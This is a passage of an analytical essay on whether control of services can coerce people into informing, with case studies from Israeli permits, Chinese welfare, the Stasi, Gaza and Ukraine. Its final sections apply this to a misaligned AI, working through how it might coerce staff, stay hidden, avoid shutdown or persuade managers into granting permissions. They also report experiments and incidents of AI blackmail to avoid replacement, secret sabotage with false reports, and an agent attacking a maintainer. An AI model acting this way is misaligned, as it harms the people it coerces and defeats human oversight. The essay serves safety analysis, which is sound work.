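These testimonies don't show how often the pressure worked, just as lists of sanctioned people leave out those who gave in to a threat. The National's *Palestinians compelled to 'favour' Israel* points out that only people who refuse to inform have reason to publicise their problems. The 32 testimonies would look the same whether nine in ten of the patients officers pressed had agreed or none had.

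The BMJ's *Israel is accused of “blackmailing” patients from Gaza Strip* reports that Israeli authorities called 533 patients for interviews between May 2009 and April 2011 and detained 12 patients and escorts. These later figures don't settle the matter, because nobody has published how many of the 533 were asked to inform or how many agreed.

The security services' own files offer the best way around the problem. MERIP's *The Intimate History of Collaboration* (2007) reports that Israeli archivists mistakenly opened files on Arab collaborators from 1948 to 1967, when most of Israel's Arab citizens lived under military rule. The historian Hillel Cohen read them before the state sealed them again. His book *Good Arabs* describes officials trading travel permits, jobs and other favours for information, so at least some people accepted such trades. But officers chose what to put in those files,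 and had reason to make their informers look useful.

More recent evidence suggests that the people under the most pressure to inform often have little useful information. The Intercept's *A Gay Palestinian Fled to Israel’s “Safe Haven”* (2026) is about Kareem, who fled Ramallah in 2024 after his father threatened to shoot him. He says Israeli officials repeatedly asked for information about friends and family and implied that providing it would make his permit easier to get. He had nothing useful to tell them. His lawyer, Tamir Blank, says many of his clients inform, willingly or under coercion, but that gay Palestinians seldom know anything valuable because their communities exclude them.

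People who are ill, poor or isolated have a lot to lose from being denied services, but a fighter's trusted friends are more likely to know where he sleeps. Denial would work best on people who are both dependent on the services and well informed, and an operator may find few of them.

Israel has also used up much of its leverage over workers. It revoked almost all permits after October 2023, and 44 Palestinian workers had died trying to cross the separation barrier by December 2025, according to union figures in The Intercept (2025). Officials can't threaten to revoke a permit that a worker has already lost. They can still offer to restore it, but he has less reason to believe that cooperation will keep it safe.

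### Is recruitment a purpose of the permits?

Yael Berda, a sociologist who previously represented Palestinians challenging security bans, argues in *The "Permit Regime"* (2020) that recruiting informers is one of the permit system's goals. After the Oslo accords of the 1990s, the army withdrew from Palestinian cities, and running agents there became harder. During the uprising that began in 2000, permits became scarce. Between 2000 and 2005 the Shin Bet classified more than 200,000 West Bank residents as security threats, and the police added another 60,000 people. Berda says that these conditions let the Shin Bet recruit thousands of informers, who traded minor information for permission to move, and that Israel came to know more about Palestinians than before the withdrawal.

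If she is right, denial can produce active help on a large scale in places where an army no longer patrols every day. That would seriously challenge the view that informing requires close control. However, the army could still raid those cities, and the permits were valuable because of its checkpoints.

Even a trivial detail from one informer can be useful, because it can make the next person overestimate the chance that the Shin Bet will catch him lying. Berda told the Associated Press that agents once asked a client about a needlepoint picture in his living room, which made him think they knew everything about him.

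It can also do harm by encouraging false reports. Berda writes that being named by an informer is one of the most common ways to get onto the blacklist. Someone who needs a permit but knows nothing has a reason to name somebody anyway, and the person named then needs a permit too. False reports can also come from people who aren't informers. Kareem's family told Israeli social services that he was a Hamas member planning an attack, and Israel revoked his permit in October 2024. A court accepted that the family's false allegations might have been the reason, and he got the permit back that December.

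The Shin Bet told the Associated Press that its bans are "solely derived from security considerations". Berda's evidence comes largely from people who wanted their bans lifted, and recruitment could be a by-product of a system that Israel built for security. Examining the bans that the Shin Bet lifted could help settle this. If it often lifted them soon after people agreed to inform, recruitment was probably part of the purpose, although officers could argue that an informer is less dangerous. The heart patient's case fits Berda's account better than the Shin Bet's, because the officer offered an identity card to a man whom Israel had just barred as a threat.

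### Welfare for potential troublemakers in China

In *Buying Inertia* (2015), the political scientist Jennifer Pan studies how Chinese officials give people they distrust dibao, a monthly payment meant to bring poor households up to a minimum income. She compares two struggling families in the city of Qingdao. Officials told a street vendor whose husband had been injured not to bother applying. In a neighbourhood ten minutes' walk away, they helped a healthy, unemployed man in his forties get the payment.

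Pan argues that officials distributing benefits favour people who might disturb public order. She interviewed more than a hundred officials and recipients, surveyed 100 neighbourhoods in four cities, and collected more than a decade of policy documents and media reports. She found that cities handed out extra benefits before politically sensitive periods, and that people with more potential to cause disruption, such as former prisoners, were more likely to receive benefits.

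She also ran an experiment with Jidong Chen and Yiqing Xu, reported in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016). They sent Chinese county governments requests for help with Dibao and randomly varied whether the writer threatened collective action. About a third of counties answered requests without a threat, and adding a threat raised the response rate by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Random assignment makes this the most secure of her results, but it concerns how officials treat applicants, not how recipients behave.

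Her 2020 book, *Welfare for Autocrats*, calls the system "repressive assistance". It gives officials a reason to visit recipients regularly, which lets them watch and lecture people who depend on them for money. The chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance* uses news announcements about Dibao and a nationally representative survey of city residents. It finds that the payments may not reduce protest and similar activity on average among the people officials target, but do deter specific acts by individuals whom officials manage and monitor closely.

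The two findings are consistent if the payments work only where officials can see what a person does. A visitor can tell whether a former prisoner has left town to petition the government, but not what that person tells friends. The average could also be misleading, because officials choose recipients who were already likely to protest. If the payments reduced their activity to the level of other residents, a simple comparison of the two groups would show no effect.

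Even the successful cases show restraint rather than active help. The system Pan describes also rewards people for seeming dangerous, so a resident who wants money may do better by threatening to protest than by behaving well. Vortherms (2022), in a review of Pan's *Welfare for Autocrats*, notes Pan's further concern that the system may anger equally poor people who are left out more than it pacifies the recipients.

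### Why East Germans informed

East Germany is a better case for studying active help. In 1989 its security service, the Stasi, had about 189,000 unofficial informers in a country of some 16 million people. The state controlled most jobs, university places and foreign travel, and no armed rival threatened the informers. If denial alone could turn many people into informers, we might expect to see it there.

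Yet the Stasi preferred to recruit people who believed in the cause. Its 1979 guidelines also allowed officers to appeal to a person's needs and interests, or to use an offence the person wanted to make up for. *Warum wird einer IM?* (1995), by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, draws on an internal Stasi survey in which informers could name several motives. About 60 percent said they had recognised that the work was necessary for society, and about half mentioned moral duty. About 40 percent named practical goals in life, about a quarter named personal advantage, and about a quarter named pressure or coercion.

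The informers were answering their own employer, so they had good reason to claim conviction and play down pressure. The categories also overlap, since a student who informed to keep her university place could have called her motive a practical goal, an advantage or pressure. The survey is weak evidence of the exact share of informers with each motive, but it suggests that pressure worked on a substantial minority. It also suggests that an actor that offers no cause to believe in could not draw on the motive informers named most often.

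People the Stasi approached could also escape recruitment fairly easily by telling a friend or colleague. The Stasi then usually lost interest, because an informer others knew about was of little use. An operator that recruited informers through denial would have the same weakness unless it also punished people for talking, and it might not find out that they had talked.

Many people inform without being pressured. *Judge Thy Neighbor* (2019), by the sociologist Patrick Bergemann, shows that people often used denunciations to settle private disputes under the Spanish Inquisition, in Romanov Russia and in Nazi Germany. An operator that cut people off based on accusations could expect plenty of these volunteers. They would inform on their own initiative, but they would accuse the people they disliked.

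### Reprisals in Gaza and Ukraine

Informing becomes much more dangerous when a rival can punish it. The UN Commission of Inquiry (2026) identified 249 cases of executions and severe violence in Gaza, which killed at least 108 people. Hamas-affiliated forces took part in at least 60, including two public executions of 11 men. The attackers accused some victims of looting, theft or drug offences rather than collaboration. Ynet's *Hamas executed, maimed dozens of Palestinians in Gaza, UN report says* (2026) adds that the perpetrators publicised many of the punishments to spread fear.

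The killings have continued. Amnesty International (2026) reports that a security group linked to Hamas and other armed groups announced on 1 July that it had executed a man for helping Israel find a senior Hamas commander. Accounts affiliated with Hamas then circulated his full name, which put his children in danger. Middle East Monitor's *Gaza security group announces public executions of Palestinians accused of collaborating* (2026) describes further executions that November.

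Some of the victims may not have collaborated with anyone. In October 2025, Hamas forces publicly shot eight men from the Dughmush family. A relative said the men had surrendered after being promised a fair trial. Some family members told Amnesty that Hamas officials later phoned to apologise and suggested that some of the killings were mistakes.

Kalyvas's argument against indiscriminate violence also applies to a rival, whose mistaken attacks on people who don't cooperate make collaboration relatively safer. In the worked example, the rival attacked one cooperator in twenty, which added ten months' income to the right side of the inequality and made denial fail. If the rival also attacks four in every hundred people who don't cooperate, cooperating raises the risk by only one percentage point. The reprisals then add two months' income instead of ten, and the right side falls to 5. That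 is less than the left side, 6.6, so denial works again.

The danger also depends on the kind of help. Ukraine does not punish people for accepting a Russian passport, but in March 2022 it criminalized many other forms of collaboration, and it has since opened thousands of cases. Attackers have also killed officials who worked for the occupiers. In June 2022, a car bomb killed Dmytro Savluchenko, who ran a department of the Russian-installed administration in Kherson. Ukrainian military intelligence claimed responsibility for the car bomb that killed the Luhansk politician Mykhailo Filiponenko in November 2023. A threat to deny services that persuades someone to accept a passport may therefore be far too weak to persuade him to take a post in the administration.

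### Can an actor without soldiers protect its helpers?

Israel gives armed protection to its most active helpers in Gaza. According to Amnesty International, it has armed and backed local militias that oppose Hamas and operate where Israeli forces are fully deployed. A Haaretz investigation, summarised by the news site Israelinfo in August 2026, found at least five bases of such groups. The groups receive weapons and protection in return for missions deep inside territory that Hamas controls. An actor that could only deny services might pay for such missions, but it could not give the fighters a safe place to return to.

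Control over services could protect helpers from some milder reprisals. If an employer dismissed a woman for informing, the operator of those services could replace her wages or threaten to close the employer's account. This works because the employer acted openly and also depends on the operator. It would do little against a masked gunman the operator could not identify.

Secrecy is the most promising substitute for shielding, since a rival cannot single out helpers it does not know about. People sometimes provide information without knowing it. The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet used fake aid projects to gather intelligence* cites an Israeli broadcaster's report that agents in Gaza set up small aid projects and sold goods to local traders. People who don't know they are helping don't need to be persuaded, though a rival could still punish them.

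But keeping a permit that others have lost can expose an informer. Kareem faced rumours of collaboration simply because he had gone to Israel. An operator could hide its informers by letting some other people keep their permits too. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 inform. If only they keep their permits, every permit holder is an informer. If the operator also lets 900 others keep theirs, only one permit holder in ten is an informer, yet 91 percent of those who refuse to help still lose their permits. Hiding a small number of informers therefore weakens the threat only slightly. This protection fails if the rival is willing to attack everyone with a permit.

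Helpers' identities also have to stay secret long after they help. A 1991 law let people in reunified Germany read their Stasi files, and many discovered which friends and colleagues had informed on them. Israel's archivists accidentally exposed files on collaborators while many of the retired ones were still alive. A network operator keeps records too, so a helper has to trust that nobody will ever steal or publish them.

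Relocation protects people only if somebody keeps their pursuers out. Kareem's family offered 35,000 shekels for finding him and hired men to bring him back from Israel. He depends on a permit that he must renew every six months and that can never lead to residency. An operator could buy a helper a plane ticket and rent her a flat, but only a government can let her into a country. Even a powerful protector can fail, as when a gunman near Moscow killed Illia Kyva, a former Ukrainian member of parliament who had sided with Russia, in December 2023. Someone who moves away can no longer report on her old neighbours, so relocation works better as a promise for later than as protection while she is informing.

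Compensation can come even later. Israel Hayom (2025) describes Bahaa al-Shuwamra of Hebron, who worked with Israeli intelligence until 2008 and later won 2 million shekels, about $565,000, in a lawsuit against the Palestinian Authority. He was one of dozens of plaintiffs who said its forces had tortured them. Few people would risk torture for a chance of winning such a case, and an operator without courts could not offer that chance.

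Payment in advance can persuade people to take risks, as Russia has shown in unoccupied parts of Ukraine. Since 2024 its agents have used the messaging app Telegram to recruit Ukrainians, some of them teenagers, to burn military vehicles and plant bombs for money. Ukraine's security service says it has detained hundreds of them. These recruits did far more than comply, though no Russian soldiers were nearby to threaten or protect them. The agents can also easily verify that a vehicle was burned, since the recruit can film it.

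The method relies on people who need money and misjudge the danger. In March 2025 a bomb killed one teenage recruit and maimed another in Ivano-Frankivsk, and Ukrainian officials said the recruits' handlers had detonated it remotely. An actor that treats helpers this way can find new ones for single tasks as long as they don't hear what happened to earlier recruits. It would have much more trouble keeping an informer for years, because the informer would have time to learn how it treats its helpers.

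## What would carry over to an AI that controlled services

Suppose a misaligned AI could freeze one person's bank account, cut off another's phone and restore both at will, but had no soldiers, police or armed robots. Nobody has observed such a system. The research on civil wars, occupations, sanctions and informers concerns people and governments with power over other people, not an AI pursuing its own goals, so applying the findings here takes some guesswork.

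AI researchers have described parts of the scenario. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI outside human control could steal money online, copy itself to scattered data centres and break into private communications to blackmail its opponents. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in a January 2026 post that AIs might coerce some people into building infrastructure for them, and that AIs could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for important physical work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that requires no threats, in which people lose influence because economies and governments stop needing their work.

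### Access, records and promises

An AI would need access to a chokepoint to cut anyone off from a service. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressure to put advanced AI into critical settings with ever wider permissions. They think this will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control if something such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggers it. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires. For example, a bank could let an AI recommend freezing an account but require an employee to do it, though this would achieve little if the employee approved every recommendation.

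The AI would also need records good enough to pick targets. It might use them better than the automated rules that blocked so many Russian bank cards, since it could read messages and consider each case in context. In the earlier example of a network with a million customers, only about one in nine of the people cut off had helped the rival. If the AI wrongly cut off 0.5 percent of innocent customers instead of 5 percent, it would cut off 6,000 defectors and 4,950 innocent customers, so slightly more than half would be defectors. Nobody has shown that an AI can detect secret help to a rival this accurately.

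Promises may be harder to make credible, because no court would enforce one made by an AI that had taken over a bank. Its developers might also retrain or replace it, and the next system might not honour the bargain. The AI could build a reputation by reliably restoring service to people who complied, but only if they knew who had cut them off and why. It could tell them by announcing its demands openly, but that would also alert the government.

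### The circularity problem

Banks, power grids and phone networks also need staff, so the AI may depend on some of the people it threatens. A technician whose account it threatens to freeze may help keep its servers running. If she and her colleagues can switch the system off, or run the service by hand, the AI needs their help before it can punish anyone, so it can't rely on punishment to get that help.

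This objection is serious, but it is weaker while the staff don't know they are helping the AI. An employee who thinks the bank's software is working normally has no reason to stop maintaining it. By the time she finds out, the AI may already control her account and her coworkers' accounts.

Human rulers also depend on people they threaten. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that those people can refuse orders. But an officer who refuses alone will probably suffer for it without changing anything.

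A technician could be in the same position. Suppose she would lose twelve months' income if she tried to shut down the AI and failed, and ending its control would be worth two months' income to her. She should try only if she thinks her chance of success is above 12/14, or about 86 percent. She will probably act if opening one circuit breaker would stop the AI, but if stopping it takes ten people at three sites, she must be nearly certain that the others will act too. The AI may also control the phones they would use to arrange it.

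The circularity argument is therefore strongest when a few people can stop the system quickly. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how safeguards against AI might fail, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that people can disconnect a model running on known equipment. But many digital services run across several data centres, companies and countries. Switching off one copy of an AI stops the wider activity only if the other parts depend on that copy or people can interrupt them too.

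### How far automation removes the need for people

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would have to repair power plants, mine raw materials and manufacture chips. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years.

The technology writer Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra published in the magazine *Asterisk*, his median estimate is that AI will need humans for another 50 years. He gives less than a 10 percent chance that it will stop needing them within 20 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never will. He argues that robots still handle objects much worse than people do, break down too often and are expensive to repair. Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their control software, which she expects to improve quickly.

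They also discuss a weaker milestone that matters more here, in which an AI makes the decisions and people do the physical work it cannot do. Cotra imagines millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, someone still has to be there. Lee expects that an AI could direct such a workforce a decade or more before robots could replace it, but he doubts that the workers would accept this arrangement.

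An AI that only wanted to control a payment network for a year would need far fewer people than either Lee or Cotra has in mind. It could freeze accounts without making new chips, as long as the existing machines kept running. But the few people it did need could be hard to replace. Lee notes that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is in the heads of particular workers, and thinks it could take decades to restart the industry if they all disappeared. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge. If they do, the workers will lose some of their power to refuse.

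Full automation would solve the AI's circularity problem, but an AI that needed no workers would also need little from people except that they stay out of its way, and it might not need even that. In the simplest catastrophe that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, an AI takes over robots and uses them to spread biological weapons, which requires no collaboration from the public. An AI with robots that could repair a power station could probably also use them to guard it, so it would no longer lack force.

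The original question therefore best fits a temporary situation in which an AI runs important services but still needs some human labour. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND thinks an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to persuade people to help it and later manage without them. An AI that wanted to rule people would also have to persuade them to help, but it would not have to manage without them later.

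### When switching it off costs too much

People might be able to switch an AI off and still decide not to. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that businesses will hand more decisions to AI because those that refuse will fall behind. Eventually people may lose the skills needed to take over again, and shutting down the AI could be as damaging as shutting down the power grid. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as more of social and cultural life passes through AI systems, a person who avoids them will miss more of it. Some activities may become impossible without AI, much as people already need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

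Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop an AI but have no workable alternative to it. They don't think this is inevitable, because independent backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed procedures for switching over would make a shutdown less disruptive.

Suppose that shutting down an AI would stop a country's payments for ten days, and that the government considers the AI's threats against individuals as harmful as losing payments for three days. The government would leave the AI running, but would shut it down if a backup could restore payments within one day. Even a slow and inconvenient backup would be enough, as long as it kept the outage shorter than three days.

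Dependence could thus protect an AI from a government that had the army and police on its side. The AI would not have to threaten to cut off services, because switching it off would cut everyone off. But that loss would be indiscriminate, falling on people whether or not they had helped the AI, so it would give the government a reason to tolerate the AI without giving any particular citizen a reason to inform for it.

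All three works argue from how markets and institutions behave, and none measures what it would take to run a bank or grid without the AI it had come to depend on. A bank, for example, could measure this directly by disconnecting its AI for a weekend and recording how many payments its staff processed. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether staff were losing the ability to process payments without the AI.

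### Cutting off the AI instead

People can also deny services to an AI. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton's post on a blog for Bank of England staff, applies Farrell and Newman's ideas about networks to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The views are his, not the bank's. An agent that can spend money can hire people, rent computers to run more copies of itself and buy advertising. Most useful spending passes through a few banks, card networks and payment companies, which can see and block it. Denton argues that cutting an agent off from them could work as a "kill switch", because an AI without money cannot act on a meaningful scale in today's economy.

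He suggests that regulators could require people to register any digital wallet an agent controls, limit how much the agent can spend and what it can buy, and prepare powers to cut it off in an emergency. An agent could partly avoid these controls by holding cryptocurrency under a false name, but it would usually have to exchange the cryptocurrency for ordinary money to hire workers or buy equipment, and regulators can watch the exchanges.

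Denton's proposal is a good response to an AI that is a customer of the payment system. Its value depends on people still running that system, and the worrying scenario is that they don't. Even then, an AI in charge of one bank would probably need electricity, network connections and computing from companies it did not control, and those companies could cut it off.

Spending limits would also restrict rewards more than punishments. An AI needs money to pay an informer, but one that already has permission to freeze accounts at a bank can do so without spending anything. To stop it, the bank would have to withdraw that permission. Small purchases are also hard to police. Denton mentions a journalist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him, and no sensible spending limit would have caught that. An agent could also act through a willing person's account, where its payments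 would look like anyone else's.

### Would an AI make threats?

The best-known evidence comes from experiments published in June 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic gave AI models access to the email of a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left the model few ways to avoid replacement other than blackmail. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

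Blackmail resembles selective denial because the loss depends on what the target does, although here the target stood to lose a secret, not a service. Another scenario came closer to denial, since the model could cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die, and some models did. Both scenarios tested only what the models would do. No real executive had to decide whether to give in, so the results don't measure how often such threats would work.

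Newer Claude models behave much better on these tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier results mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do.

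They then tried several remedies on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including one for blackmail. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training it on conversations in which an AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well and needed much less text.

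The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test. But a good score on a familiar test offers only limited reassurance. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

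Other developers' models vary in how often they take harmful actions. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how to adjust the trust that AI models place in their users, ran a version of Anthropic's tests on six models that anyone can download. Without adjustment, five of them never took the harmful action, while Qwen 3.5 27B took it in 76 percent of runs. Adjusting that model's trust moved its rate to anywhere between 8 and 92 percent. Someone choosing an AI to run a payment network would therefore learn little about it from how AI models behave on average.

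At least one case has also occurred outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision.

The researchers' own experiments suggest that an AI might misuse its access quietly instead of threatening anyone. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro helped run an AI laboratory's experiments and had objected to one of them. It interfered with that experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run, it swapped a file so that the experiment had no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally. It confessed only when a colleague asked direct questions. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered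 secretly, and the researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce bad behaviour, so these rates don't show how common sabotage is in real work. But an AI that wanted to control a service could begin the same way, by using permissions it already had without its colleagues noticing anything unusual.

### Persuasion as a way around the problem

An AI that could persuade its staff would have less need to threaten them. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), Levy, Yang and Pelrine asked eight researchers to assess five imaginary cases in which an AI misleads someone at an AI company. In one, a security analyst comes to ignore important alerts. In another, an engineer approves code with a hidden weakness. On average, the researchers estimated that the scheming AI would raise the chance of a harmful decision by about 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with the same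 person using an AI that was not scheming.

The eight experts disagreed widely. For the engineer, one expected an increase of less than 5 points because other AI systems would catch the weakness. Several expected more than 30, and one of them thought engineers would trust an assistant that had been reliable. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence about the true number, but the increase is worth measuring. Levy and colleagues propose experiments to compare people's decisions after advice from an honest AI and a misleading one.

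If the estimates are roughly right, persuasion could help an AI with the circularity problem. Suppose a bank's managers consider 100 requests a year to give an AI wider permissions, and would wrongly approve five of them without manipulation. If manipulation raised that rate by 25 percentage points, they would wrongly approve 30. The AI would gain access to more services without threatening anyone, and the managers would think they had made ordinary business decisions.

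The estimates don't measure how well denial would work, because the study deliberately leaves out bribes, blackmail and other incentives. Unlike persuasion, which changes what people believe about their situation, freezing an account changes the situation itself. Denial and persuasion could also undermine each other. An AI that has spent months earning an engineer's trust could lose it the first time it threatens her, and a clumsy attempt at persuasion may make her check its work more carefully.

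The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model had used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer during a test.

### From one threat to a system of rule

In all these cases, the AI wanted one decision from one person. Ruling a population is much harder because thousands of people have to know what the AI demands, expect it to notice if they disobey, and believe that it will leave them alone if they obey. They also have to keep obeying after somebody refuses.

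Blackmail is hard to extend to so many people, because the AI needs a damaging secret about each of them. Denial of services is easier to extend, since almost everyone has a bank account or a phone. But the more people an AI threatens, the harder it is to stay hidden. Suppose that each person has a 10 percent chance of going to the police, whatever the others do. If the AI threatens 20 people, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them will report it.

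An AI working in secret could therefore coerce only a few people for long, so it would have to choose them carefully. A manager who can grant it wider permissions would be far more useful than an ordinary customer. Once the authorities knew about it, the AI could continue only if shutting it down was impossible or too disruptive. Even then, customers could switch to cash, and the AI could not protect its informers from violence.

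Governing would also require routine work that making a single threat does not. The AI would have to correct mistaken freezes, check whether informers were telling the truth and replace technicians who quit. Software could do much of this, and an AI might do it more consistently than a human bureaucracy. None of the experiments tested whether an AI could do this work, because each ended soon after showing whether the model would misbehave.

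Researchers could safely study part of the problem with a game in which a program controls each volunteer's earnings and demands favours. The players could vote to switch the program off, but they would all lose some money if they did. Varying the number of votes required and the size of the loss would show when people give in one by one and when they act together. The stakes would be far smaller than losing a real bank account, but the game would measure how people respond to such threats, which the existing AI experiments do not.
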